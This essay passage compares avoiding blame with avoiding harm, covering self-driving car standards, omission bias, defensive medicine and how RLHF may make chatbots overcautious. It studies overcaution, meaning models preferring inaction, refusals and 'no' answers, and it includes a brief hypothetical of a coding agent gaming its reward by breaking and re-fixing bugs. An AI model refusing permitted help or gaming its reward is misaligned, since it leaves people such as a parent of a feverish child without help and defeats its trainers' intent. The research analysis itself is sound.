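The draft follows a long review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms in Britain. They considered three standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use.

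The standard of never causing a crash through one's own fault is close to RSS. A car could meet it and still hit pedestrians who stepped out unexpectedly. Comparing cars with the average driver measures harm more directly, but the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a good overall record could hide careless driving in particular places. The careful and competent driver is a standard for conduct, and how much harm it prevents depends on what people think such a driver would do.

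The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce reliable figures, and crash statistics are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles that inspectors can test a car against before anyone gets hurt. These include obeying traffic law, predicting hazards, adapting to road conditions and taking particular care around people such as children and cyclists.

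Because the standard is written in words, it can cover situations that nobody put into a formula, but people may disagree about what it means. In government-commissioned workshops, participants could easily describe careful driving but often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that don't get tired or distracted. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

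According to *Automated vehicles*, a draft United Nations regulation uses almost the same words and would come into force in early 2027 if adopted. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific definition, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Unlike RSS, Britain's Act separately requires an improvement in road safety, and the government must check every year whether the vehicles are achieving it. A fleet that followed every principle but injured more people would fail this requirement.

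*Automated vehicles* cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries. These figures don't show whether a particular crash was avoidable, or how the cars compare with careful and competent drivers, who presumably crash less than average.

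Waymo uses a model of a fully attentive human to judge particular crashes. The consultation paper says that an unnamed operator compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who is never distracted or tired, and suggests that such a driver may resemble a careful and competent one. The resemblance is only partial, because a driver can pay full attention and still drive too fast for the road.

### Two miles an hour in Santa Monica

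The Santa Monica crash, in which a Waymo car hit a child who ran out between stopped cars near a school, shows how much this difference matters. The car did well on both tests. It was traveling at 17 mph, well within the speed limit. By Waymo's account, it hit the child at under 6 mph, while the attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

A simple calculation suggests that the crash was still avoidable. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a given distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount. Here, that amount was at least

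17² − 6² = 253,

with speeds in miles per hour. The square root of 253 is 15.9. If the car had been going at 15.9 mph or slower, and had braked at the same point and just as hard, it would have stopped before it reached the child. The limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet earlier.

This estimate is rough because it combines the federal investigators' figure for the car's initial speed with Waymo's figure for its speed at contact, and assumes that the child would have run into the same spot. A slower car would have arrived a little later, when the child might have been somewhere else. It would also have travelled less far before the brakes took effect, leaving it more room to brake.

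The attentive-driver model couldn't show this, because it puts the human in the same situation as the car. If the imaginary driver also starts at 17 mph and slows to 14 mph, the square of the speed falls by only 17² − 14² = 93, little more than a third of the car's reduction.

RSS could count the speed against the car, depending on another setting. Its rule about limited visibility lets a car assume that a person hidden behind a parked vehicle won't come out faster than some maximum speed. A child hidden 1.5 m from the car's path and walking at 1 m/s would reach it in 1.5 seconds. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 1.45 seconds to stop from 17 mph, so that speed is just slow enough. If the regulator wants cars to be ready for a child running at 2 m/s, the car has only 0.75 seconds to stop and would have to slow to about 4.5 mph.

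Even under RSS, the same driving could therefore count as blameless or much too fast, depending on the speed assumed for hidden pedestrians. A low speed would not account for how children behave outside schools, while a high one would slow traffic to walking pace beside every row of parked cars. A regulator could set a lower speed for most streets and a higher one near schools at drop-off time.

The British principles would put the initial speed directly in question, since they cover predicting hazards and taking care around children. They don't specify how fast a careful driver would have gone, so an inspector would have to judge that. The US regulator investigating the crash faces much the same question.

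An engineer can make that judgment easier by also working out how much time the slower speed would have added. Passing 100 m of stopped cars takes less than two seconds longer at 15 mph than at 17 mph. A delay that short would hardly reduce the score in the blameworthiness formula, so the blameworthiness of driving at 17 mph would nearly equal the added risk to the child.

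## What people do when they are trying to avoid blame

Slowing down outside a school lowers both the risk of injuring a child and the blame a driver can expect, but in other situations the safer choice attracts more blame.

Suppose a doctor can treat an illness or leave it alone. Treatment has a 1% chance of causing a serious harm, counted as 10 units of harm. If that happens, people give the doctor 10 points of blame. Without treatment, the same harm has a 5% chance of happening, but people attribute it to the illness and give the doctor only 1 point.

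| Option | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Blame if harm occurs | Expected blame |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Treat | 1% | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Don't treat | 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |

A doctor who wants to avoid blame will withhold treatment that a doctor who wants to prevent harm would give, even though withholding it exposes the patient to five times the expected harm.

The cause of this reversal is that people assign different amounts of blame for the same harm. Let k(a) be the blame people assign per unit of harm when someone does *a*. Then

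B(a) = k(a) × H(a).

Here k is 1 for treating and 0.1 for not treating. Not treating is five times as harmful, but k is ten times as high for treating, so treating has the higher expected blame. If people gave 3 points of blame for harm to an untreated patient, the expected blame for not treating would be 0.15, and the doctor would treat.

These numbers are invented. Whether avoiding blame leads to harm in practice depends on what changes k, and by how much.

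### Harm from doing nothing

Many people judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or even greater harm caused by not acting. Psychologists call this omission bias. Spranca, Minsk and Baron tested for it in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (1991) with a story about John, a club tennis player who faces the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the restaurant's house dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing. Either way, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins.

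Of the 57 students who read the endings side by side, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. Most of those who rated his silence as less immoral thought he had done less to cause the stomach ache. One wrote that John "doesn't plant the seed" but "just lets it grow." In a second story, a witness to a car accident could get an innocent driver fined by lying or by keeping quiet, and 68% thought keeping quiet was less immoral.

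Silence can also be a sign of weaker intentions, so Spranca and colleagues wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it unprompted. Of the 33 students who agreed that John's intention was the same whether or not he spoke, 10 still thought speaking was worse, and none thought silence was worse. The drop from 65% to 30% suggests that inferences about intention explain part of the bias, although the researchers also changed the question and left out the outcome. One student who considered John equally immoral either way remarked that he had "less blood on his hands" if he stayed silent, because nobody else would know.

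A further experiment posed a choice similar to the doctor's. An infection had a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a treatment that prevented this had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Forty-eight students rated both options from the viewpoint of a doctor, a patient and a public health official. Most preferred treatment, the safer option. On a scale from −100 to 100, treating scored about 49 on average and doing nothing about −37. But in 19 of 144 comparisons (13%), students preferred to do nothing. When the researchers swapped the two risks, making treatment the riskier option, students preferred it in only 3 of 144 comparisons. One student admitted that treatment was slightly safer in the original case, "but the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred."

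In the tennis and witness stories, students who distinguished between acting and not acting rated the harmful omission 28 points less immoral, on average, on a 100-point scale. Suppose the doctor would get 80 points of blame for brain damage from the treatment and, with the same 28-point discount, 52 for brain damage from the infection. Expected blame would be 0.15 × 80 = 12 for treating and 0.20 × 52 = 10.4 for doing nothing, so avoiding blame would mean accepting the higher risk. If the untreated risk were above about 23%, treating would bring less expected blame. A discount of this size can reverse a close decision, but not one where doing nothing is five times as dangerous. This is only a rough estimate, since the students were judging deliberate harm and rating immorality, not blame.

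*Omission bias*, a preregistered experiment with 313 participants, replicated one of these studies and also tested whether the effect holds when each person sees only one version. Participants again rated harm as more immoral when someone caused it by acting than by failing to act.

Vaccination is the best-known practical case, where a parent who refuses a vaccine leaves a child exposed to a disease that nobody chose. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, report that people hesitated to vaccinate an imaginary child if the vaccine could kill, even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child. They hesitated more when told of a "risk group" for death from the vaccine, although the overall chance of death was the same and no test could show who was in the group. One possible reason is that a parent can imagine being told afterwards that they should have known the child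 was at risk.

*Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, by Connolly and Reb, questions whether such reluctance is a bias or has much to do with omission. A parent may hesitate, for instance, because they distrust the stated risks. The reasons students gave in the brain damage experiment are more direct evidence that some people avoid acting because they expect blame.

People's leniency towards inaction may not extend to machines, since they blamed robots more for leaving the runaway train alone than for diverting it. In the earlier experiments by Spranca and colleagues, 4 of 32 students thought that a mechanic who left a train heading towards three men behaved at least as well as one who switched it towards two. A robot that followed those students' judgment and left the train alone would attract the kind of blame they were trying to avoid.

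### Doing what others do

Doing nothing protects people from blame only when others expect them to do nothing. Ritov and Baron found in 1994 that when people expected someone to act, they judged a bad outcome more harshly if that person had not acted. So k is higher for whichever choice is unusual, acting or not acting.

Penalty kicks in football show how this might work. The ball reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to decide whether to jump to one side or stay in the middle before seeing clearly where the ball is going. *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) analysed 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. Goalkeepers jumped 94% of the time and saved 13% of those shots. They stayed in the middle 18 times and saved 6 shots, or 33%.

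Bar-Eli and colleagues suggest that goalkeepers jump because conceding a goal feels worse if they have just stood there. They surveyed 32 leading Israeli goalkeepers, and 25 thought jumping was more normal than staying in the middle. Seventeen said they would feel equally bad about a goal whether they had jumped or stayed, with 15 of them giving the maximum rating both times. Of the other 15, 11 would feel worse if they had stayed and 4 if they had jumped. This difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

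The evidence that jumping leads to more goals is weaker than the save rates suggest. Goalkeepers stayed in the middle for 18 kicks, and ten of those happened to go to the middle, a much larger share than the 29% of all kicks that went there. Goalkeepers saved six of those ten and none of the other eight. If they had always stayed in the middle and kickers had not adapted, they would have saved about 0.6 × 29% = 17% of kicks. The same calculation gives about 12% for always jumping left and 11% for always jumping right. The advantage of staying is therefore much smaller than in the raw save rates, and the 0.6 comes from only ten kicks.

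Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge that kickers would also adapt. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) argues that this adaptation undermines their conclusion. It treats the kick as a game in which each player responds to the other, and finds that goalkeepers' choices are very close to the best available. Its data include 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga. Singh and Mukherjee (2026), in *Replication*, also conclude that jumping is not a mistake.

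If these critics are right, the custom that protects goalkeepers from criticism is also a good way to prevent goals. This is common, since customs often develop because they work. But following custom to avoid blame becomes risky when a better option appears. A doctor who tries a safer but unfamiliar treatment is blamed more for a death than one who uses the standard treatment, so doctors who want to avoid blame will wait for others to try it first.

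Bar-Eli and colleagues suspect that governments and central banks behave similarly. When the economy is weak, people expect officials to act, so officials may change a policy even if the change is not worth the risk. When the economy is strong, officials may leave policy alone even if they think a change would help, because people would blame the change for any later downturn.

### Passing decisions on

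Managers have more ways to protect themselves. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) defines a decision as defensive if the manager thinks one option is best for the organisation but deliberately chooses another for self-protection. A typical example is a manager who has already chosen a plan but hires consultants to take the blame if it fails.

The researchers asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5, with 80% reporting at least one and 17% reporting five or more. The true figures could be higher, since people may not want to admit to such decisions. The invitation was also passed down the hierarchy, and managers who expected embarrassing answers from their staff might not have forwarded it.

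These figures cover more than fear of blame for harm. Of the examples managers gave, 35% were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% were about giving in to superiors. One manager avoided an unpleasant conversation by keeping a senior colleague in the team, despite being fairly sure that this would damage the team's work. Sixteen months later, some services had stalled and people were leaving.

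Managers whose teams dealt with mistakes constructively reported fewer defensive decisions (a correlation of −0.31). The questionnaire asked, for example, whether the team's first response to an error was to look for the person responsible. The correlation alone can't show that looking for culprits causes defensive decisions, because managers who feel threatened may both protect themselves and judge their team harshly. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from an experiment in which 315 managers responded to scenarios. Defensive decisions increased when people both felt unsafe speaking up or admitting mistakes and had a leader who did not seem authentic. The researchers' first estimate was that the opportunities lost to such decisions were worth 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue.

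In *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood describes three ways officials avoid blame, according to Boerbaitz's review of the same name. They can change how an event looks, for instance by spinning the story or keeping a low profile. They can change who is formally responsible by moving powers to another unit or an advisory board. Or they can change how they work, for instance by adopting strict protocols. If a decision turns out badly, an official can then defend it with records showing that they followed the protocol.

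All three can reduce blame without reducing harm. Suppose the doctor in the opening example leaves the illness untreated, but first gets a committee to approve the decision. If the committee takes half the blame, the doctor's expected blame falls from 0.05 to 0.025, while the patient's expected harm is still 0.5. Participants in the shared-control experiments blamed a machine less when its backup was a human, so a car maker could lower its car's share of the blame by adding a human supervisor who was too slow to prevent any crashes.

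Boerbaitz also reports Hood's point that blame avoidance can do some good. A director who gives powers to an advisory board after a failure may both escape future blame and improve the organisation. The public can learn how an agency works from accusations and counter-accusations. Blame avoidance is therefore hard to measure, because an outsider can't easily tell why someone created a new committee or checklist.

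Officials may also expect more blame for failures than credit for successes. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* quotes the researchers Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, who conclude that performance data can encourage officials to avoid low scores instead of aiming for high ones. Doing very little may then be safest. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis use the title phrase to describe officials making worse decisions, or none, because they fear a personal loss. They point out that much of administrative law deals with the opposite danger, that officials will favor a particular interest over the public's.

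### Defensive medicine

The best evidence on the downsides of avoiding blame comes from medicine. Patients can sue doctors for negligence, and when a change in the law weakens that threat, researchers can see what doctors do.

Doctors practice defensive medicine when they make a choice mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit or complaint. They may order scans, prescribe antibiotics or make specialist referrals that they think are unnecessary. They may also stop performing risky operations or avoid patients who seem likely to sue.

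In a survey that Studdert and colleagues published in 2005, 93% of 824 American doctors said they practised defensive medicine. When doctors described their most recent defensive act, 43% mentioned a scan that was not clinically necessary. Of all respondents, 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for instance by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients with complicated problems. The results don't describe doctors in general, because the respondents were specialists in fields where lawsuits are common, in Pennsylvania, at a time when insurance premiums were rising steeply.

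Surveys are even less reliable for estimating costs. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer cite a report in which the staffing company Jackson Healthcare used doctors' opinions to attribute about 30% of US health spending to defensive medicine. Mello and colleagues estimated in 2010 that defensive medicine cost about $46 billion a year, or 2 to 3% of spending. Doctors who dislike malpractice law have a reason to give a high figure. They may also find it hard to say why they ordered a particular scan, because it might protect them from a lawsuit, reassure the patient, earn the hospital money and have a small chance of finding something.

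Researchers can study changes in the law instead of relying on doctors' explanations. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan used records of elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 to compare states that had passed laws directly reducing doctors' liability, such as limits on damages, with states that had not. The reforms cut medical spending on these patients by 5 to 9% without substantial effects on deaths or complications, so the extra care had apparently been protecting doctors more than patients.

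The states that passed reforms may have differed from the others in ways that also affected spending. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) instead studies the US military, where active-duty members can't sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital but can if a civilian hospital treats them. Their family members can sue in either case. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, more of the local patients had to use civilian ones. From these changes, Frakes and Gruber found what they call suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits lowered spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients' health.

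Other reforms had little effect. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made it much harder to sue over emergency care by requiring patients to prove gross negligence. Waxman and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*, looked for changes in advanced scans, hospital admissions and charges in each state. The only reduction among the nine comparisons was a 3.6% fall in charges per visit in Georgia. Some emergency doctors may have been ordering scans for reasons other than fear of blame. Others may have been just as afraid as before, since a doctor can still face a complaint, an investigation or a grieving family after the law changes.

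Extra tests can do harm as well as waste money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 patients with a certain kind of headache has a bleed that the doctor will miss without a scan. A missed bleed counts as 100 units of harm and gets the doctor 10 points of blame. Scanning everyone would catch all the bleeds, but radiation from the scans would give 1 in 5,000 patients a cancer years later, which also counts as 100 units of harm. Expected harm per patient is 0.01 without the scan and 0.02 with it. But nobody could trace a cancer to a particular scan, so the doctor's expected blame per patient is 0.001 without the scan and zero with it.

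Refusing a risky patient can also protect a surgeon from blame. If the patient finds no other surgeon and dies, the surgeon who refused may never hear about it, and the death won't appear in that surgeon's record. Likewise, an AI system that declined every difficult request would leave its developers with few harmful answers to explain, even if the people it turned away came to harm.

### Fear of blame as a reason to take care

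Defenders of liability can reply that these studies mostly measure its costs, while its purpose is to prevent injuries. A hospital that has to pay for its negligence has a financial reason to check drug doses and count surgical instruments. If it pays in full for every injury that reasonable care would have prevented, reasonable care is also its cheapest policy.

Some evidence suggests that liability deters careless medical care. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, by Zabinski and Black, compared hospitals in five American states that limited malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals in states that had no such reform. It used standard measures of adverse events that good care can often prevent, and found that these events gradually became more common after the limits took effect. The states may have differed in other ways, but the result is what deterrence would predict.

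The design of liability law matters too. Using American births from 1989 to 2001, Currie and MacLeod (2008) found in *First Do No Harm?* that one kind of reform, limits on damages for pain and suffering, increased both caesareans and complications of labour. Many people regard unnecessary caesareans as defensive medicine, so they would expect weaker liability to make them less common.

Another reform reduced both. Under joint and several liability, an injured patient could collect all the damages from any one of the parties at fault, often the hospital because it had the most money. Some states changed the rule so that each party paid something closer to its own share. Doctors then had more to lose from their own mistakes, and births became safer. In this case, moving blame towards the people who made the decisions seems to have reduced harm.

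The evidence from roads is less consistent. No-fault insurance laws make drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries and limit the right to sue the other driver. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that these laws led to more traffic deaths in the United States, but a RAND study by Loughran (2001) found no clear effect on accidents. Liability may add less to drivers' caution than to hospitals' because drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, which could kill them.

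The findings on deterrence and defensive medicine don't necessarily conflict. Kessler and McClellan mainly measured whether heart patients died or had serious complications, while Zabinski and Black counted a range of hospital errors. Liability could make nurses and surgeons more careful while also leading doctors to order useless scans. Its overall effect on health would depend on which response was larger, which could differ between a maternity ward and an emergency department.

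### When the two goals coincide

Avoiding blame reliably avoids harm if people assign the same blame per unit of harm to every option. The rates can differ somewhat, because if one option is five times as harmful as another, people can blame the safer one up to five times as much per unit of harm before the ranking reverses. Blame is therefore a better guide when one option is far more dangerous than when the risks are close. This may be why it works well for drunk driving and badly for choosing between two treatments.

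Keeping k roughly equal requires people to notice harm from doing nothing as easily as they notice harm from acting, and to ask just as readily whether the agent could have prevented it. They also have to be able to trace the harm. A wrong drug dose usually leaves a record, but a cancer caused by a scan or the death of a patient whom nobody would treat may not. When someone chooses an unusual option, people have to compare its risks with those of the usual one instead of treating the unusual choice as a fault in itself.

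The blame must also stay with whoever can reduce the risk. If shifting blame to a consultant costs less than fixing the problem, a manager who cares only about blame will hire the consultant. Reducing the harm therefore has to be the cheapest way to reduce the blame. The change to joint and several liability brought the law closer to this by making it harder for doctors to leave the hospital to pay the damages.

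These conditions concern what people learn to do from being blamed, not whether the blame is fair. Spranca and colleagues accept that there are often good reasons to judge omissions less harshly, since people may fail to act because of ignorance, and harmful acts usually involve worse intentions. A doctor who didn't know about a treatment may deserve little blame for not using it. But a designer who built that leniency into a machine's rules would be telling it to withhold the treatment even when it had information about the risks.

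Designers can look for such errors by listing the realistic options, including doing nothing and handing the decision to someone else, and estimating the harm and blame for each. If ranking the options by harm gives a different order from ranking them by blame, the designer should find out what has raised or lowered k. If the cause is a harm that the estimate left out, such as the loss of trust when a doctor treats someone without consent, the designer should correct the estimate. If the only difference is that one option is customary or hard to trace, the rule should follow expected harm.

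## What language models learn from people's judgments

Chatbot developers usually show raters several answers to the same request, ask which is best, and train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. They rely on these judgments because users may ask about anything, so developers can rarely list a model's options and estimate the harm of each. If raters reject answers that might attract blame, the model will learn to avoid such answers.

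### How ratings become a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, describe it as changing the probabilities of a model's outputs to bring them closer to the answers people want. In a common version, developers first train a second model to predict the raters' choices. This reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the developers fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

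1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a feverish four-year-old. The chatbot can give the dose for the child's weight or tell the parent to ask a doctor. If it gives the wrong dose, a rater can point to the mistake. If it says to ask a doctor, and the parent can't reach one and guesses badly, the rater never sees the result, and the bad guess looks like the parent's fault anyway. A rater who is thinking about blame may therefore prefer "ask a doctor", even if that answer leaves the child at greater risk.

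Training can turn a slight preference like this into a fixed habit. Say that 60% of raters prefer "ask a doctor" and 40% prefer the dose, so that the odds are 1.5 to 1. If the chatbot used to give the two answers equally often, the training goal is best met when it gives them in the ratio

1.5^(1/β) to 1,

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1, and 98% of parents will hear that they should ask a doctor. Four in ten raters disagreed, but their view has almost vanished from the model's behaviour.

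These numbers are invented, and raters' preferences could also push a model the other way. In the experiments on flattery, people gave higher ratings to answers that took their side, and a parent with a sick child might well rate the answer with the dose above the referral. Researchers have to measure whether a particular model is too cautious.

Praise and blame can also train an algorithm to do the wrong thing when people use them to give directions. Martin and Cushman's idea that punishment teaches assumes that the learner works out what the teacher wants, but an algorithm that maximises its total score responds only to the points. Suppose a trainer gives a coding agent 2 points for each bug it fixes and takes away 1 point for each bug it introduces. An agent that fixes all five bugs in a program and stops gets 10 points. An agent that keeps breaking and repairing the same line gains a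 point each time, so it gets the most points by never finishing. The trainer could prevent this by making the penalty at least as large as the reward, but someone who thinks of the points as messages has no reason to check how they add up.

### A preference for doing nothing

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave language models and people the same dilemmas to look for signs of excessive caution. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

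The first study compared language models with 285 people from a representative US sample. Thirteen of its 22 dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, set costs and benefits against a moral rule. The other nine, such as whether a household should save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. People also have an omission bias, which the models exaggerated.

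According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps a lot of people.

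Cheung and colleagues report that the models were more altruistic than people overall. Judging from their figures, much of this altruism seems to have been a preference for inaction. If the altruistic option were to act in half the questions and to do nothing in the other half, a model would choose it about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for people, without being any more willing to make an effort for others.

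The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas so that the same decision could be a "yes" or a "no". Most of the models leaned towards "no" whichever decision it stood for. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, names GPT-4o as the exception.

A third study, with 491 participants, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. In 404 Media's example, someone is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. The wording changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the four models' answers changed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

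### Is blame the cause?

To find out where the biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The first had only been pretrained, meaning it had learned to predict text. The second was the chatbot Meta made from it. The third, Centaur, had been further trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed the two biases. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot had caused the biases, and that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such problems.

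This is good evidence that the biases entered after pretraining, but it doesn't show that raters' ideas about blame caused them. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained an earlier model, Llama 2, first on 27,540 sample questions and answers and then with RLHF. Either step could make a model cautious. So could a developer's instructions to avoid harm, even if no rater thought about blame.

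The comparison with the other two versions also has limits. A pretrained model often doesn't answer the question it is given, and a model that answers haphazardly won't favour inaction or any other choice. Centaur learned to imitate participants in experiments, so its answers were unsurprisingly closer to people's.

Raters' blame judgments would explain the models' preference for inaction fairly well. Raters who judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions would pass that tendency on to the models, and training could magnify it, as in the example of the feverish child. The preference for "no" is harder to explain this way because the people in these studies barely showed one, so there was little to magnify. One guess is that raters reward models for turning down harmful requests, and the habit of refusing spreads to questions where "no" isn't a refusal.

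A direct test would train two copies of the same pretrained model, each on the choices of a different group of raters. One group would choose the answer that people would blame less, and the other would choose the answer likely to do less harm. If the model trained on the first group's choices favoured inaction more, blame would be at least part of the cause. Cheung and colleagues' comparison can't replace this test, because it changes everything about the training at once.

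### What newer models do

The models in Cheung and colleagues' study are now old. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, some more recent, on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for you to ask, and the question is whether you will. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will intervene.

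Someone who thinks the deer should die will say "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live will give the opposite answers. A model that says "no" both times has chosen inaction twice, and one that says "yes" both times has chosen to intervene twice, although either way the deer lives in one case and dies in the other. The table gives results for eight of the models.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
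|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

A model that flipped a coin for each answer would choose inaction both times in 25% of pairs and action both times in another 25%. The difference between the first two columns is therefore more informative than the first column alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is usually consistent, but when it isn't, it nearly always chooses inaction both times. Grok 4.3 sometimes chooses inaction both times and sometimes action both times, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's inconsistent answers mostly favor action. In each of the three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger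 model chose inaction both times less often than the smaller one. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49.1% in the small version and 11.0% in the large one.

The rates overstate how often models would choose inaction twice on ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues began with 657 pairs and kept only those on which members of an AI panel took opposite sides. The members answered as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher. Eight of the models chose inaction twice in about 30% of the selected pairs, but in only about 17% of a random sample from all 657. The researchers also didn't ask people the questions, so their results can't show whether newer models still exaggerate the human bias.

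A more basic problem with the design is that doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model biased towards the word "no" would appear to favour inaction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the hypothesis that models agree too readily, as people often do in surveys. It found instead that they leaned towards "no" whether this meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, changing the options from a neutral A and B to "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model.

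When a model answers "no" to a moral dilemma, it may be rejecting the proposal, favoring the word "no", or choosing whichever option comes last. To separate these explanations, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, independently varied the wording, order and labels in 20 moral dilemmas and put them to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about 1.35 million times in all. Huang scored each influence from −1 to 1, where 0 means no influence.

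With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall lean, at −0.91. A bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a bias towards the option printed last accounted for the other −0.21. After Huang adjusted for both, there was no clear sign that the model preferred to reject proposals. So at least some of a chatbot's apparent moral caution may be a bias towards certain words, which could also explain some of Claude's inaction in Lee and colleagues' test.

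Newer models had other problems. GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning turned off, seemed almost neutral between "yes" and "no", at −0.08, so a developer who tested only for a bias towards "no" would have passed it. But when the options had neutral labels, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a pull of 0.42. It leaned towards approving of an act when asked whether it approved, and towards opposing the same act when asked whether it opposed it.

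Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and the typical correlation between the decisions and the models' ratings on graded scales was 0.87. Letting models answer in their own words is probably a better way to find out what they would advise, and it is closer to how people use chatbots.

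Models that reason at length before they answer may also be more likely to recommend action. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of asking two OpenAI models 1,000 times each for advice about the runaway train. GPT-4o said "yes" to diverting it 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, a reasoning model, said so 99.2% of the time. When the only way to stop the train was to push a man off a footbridge, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. These dilemmas are famous, so a model may have learned the standard discussion of them. Small changes in presentation can also change a model's answers a great deal. When Oh and Demberg relabelled two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", an old Llama model's apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed.

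Researchers disagree about whether models generally favor the status quo. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites tests by Malberg and colleagues in which models favored change on average, and tests by Horton and colleagues in which they favored the status quo. The paper suggests that earlier prompts often combined several cues, such as calling an option the current one and implying that someone recommended it.

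### Copying and exaggerating

If models learn from human text and human ratings, they may also learn to let outcomes affect how much they blame someone. Almeida and colleagues tested how closely models match human moral and legal judgments by repeating eight published experiments, including Kneer and Skoczeń's work on hindsight, with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat. For most experiments, they collected 100 answers from each model.

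Across the eight experiments, the models' answers often correlated strongly with people's, but the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in humans. In Knobe's story about the company chairman, for example, most people had called the harm to the environment intentional and the help unintentional, whereas GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro gave those answers every time.

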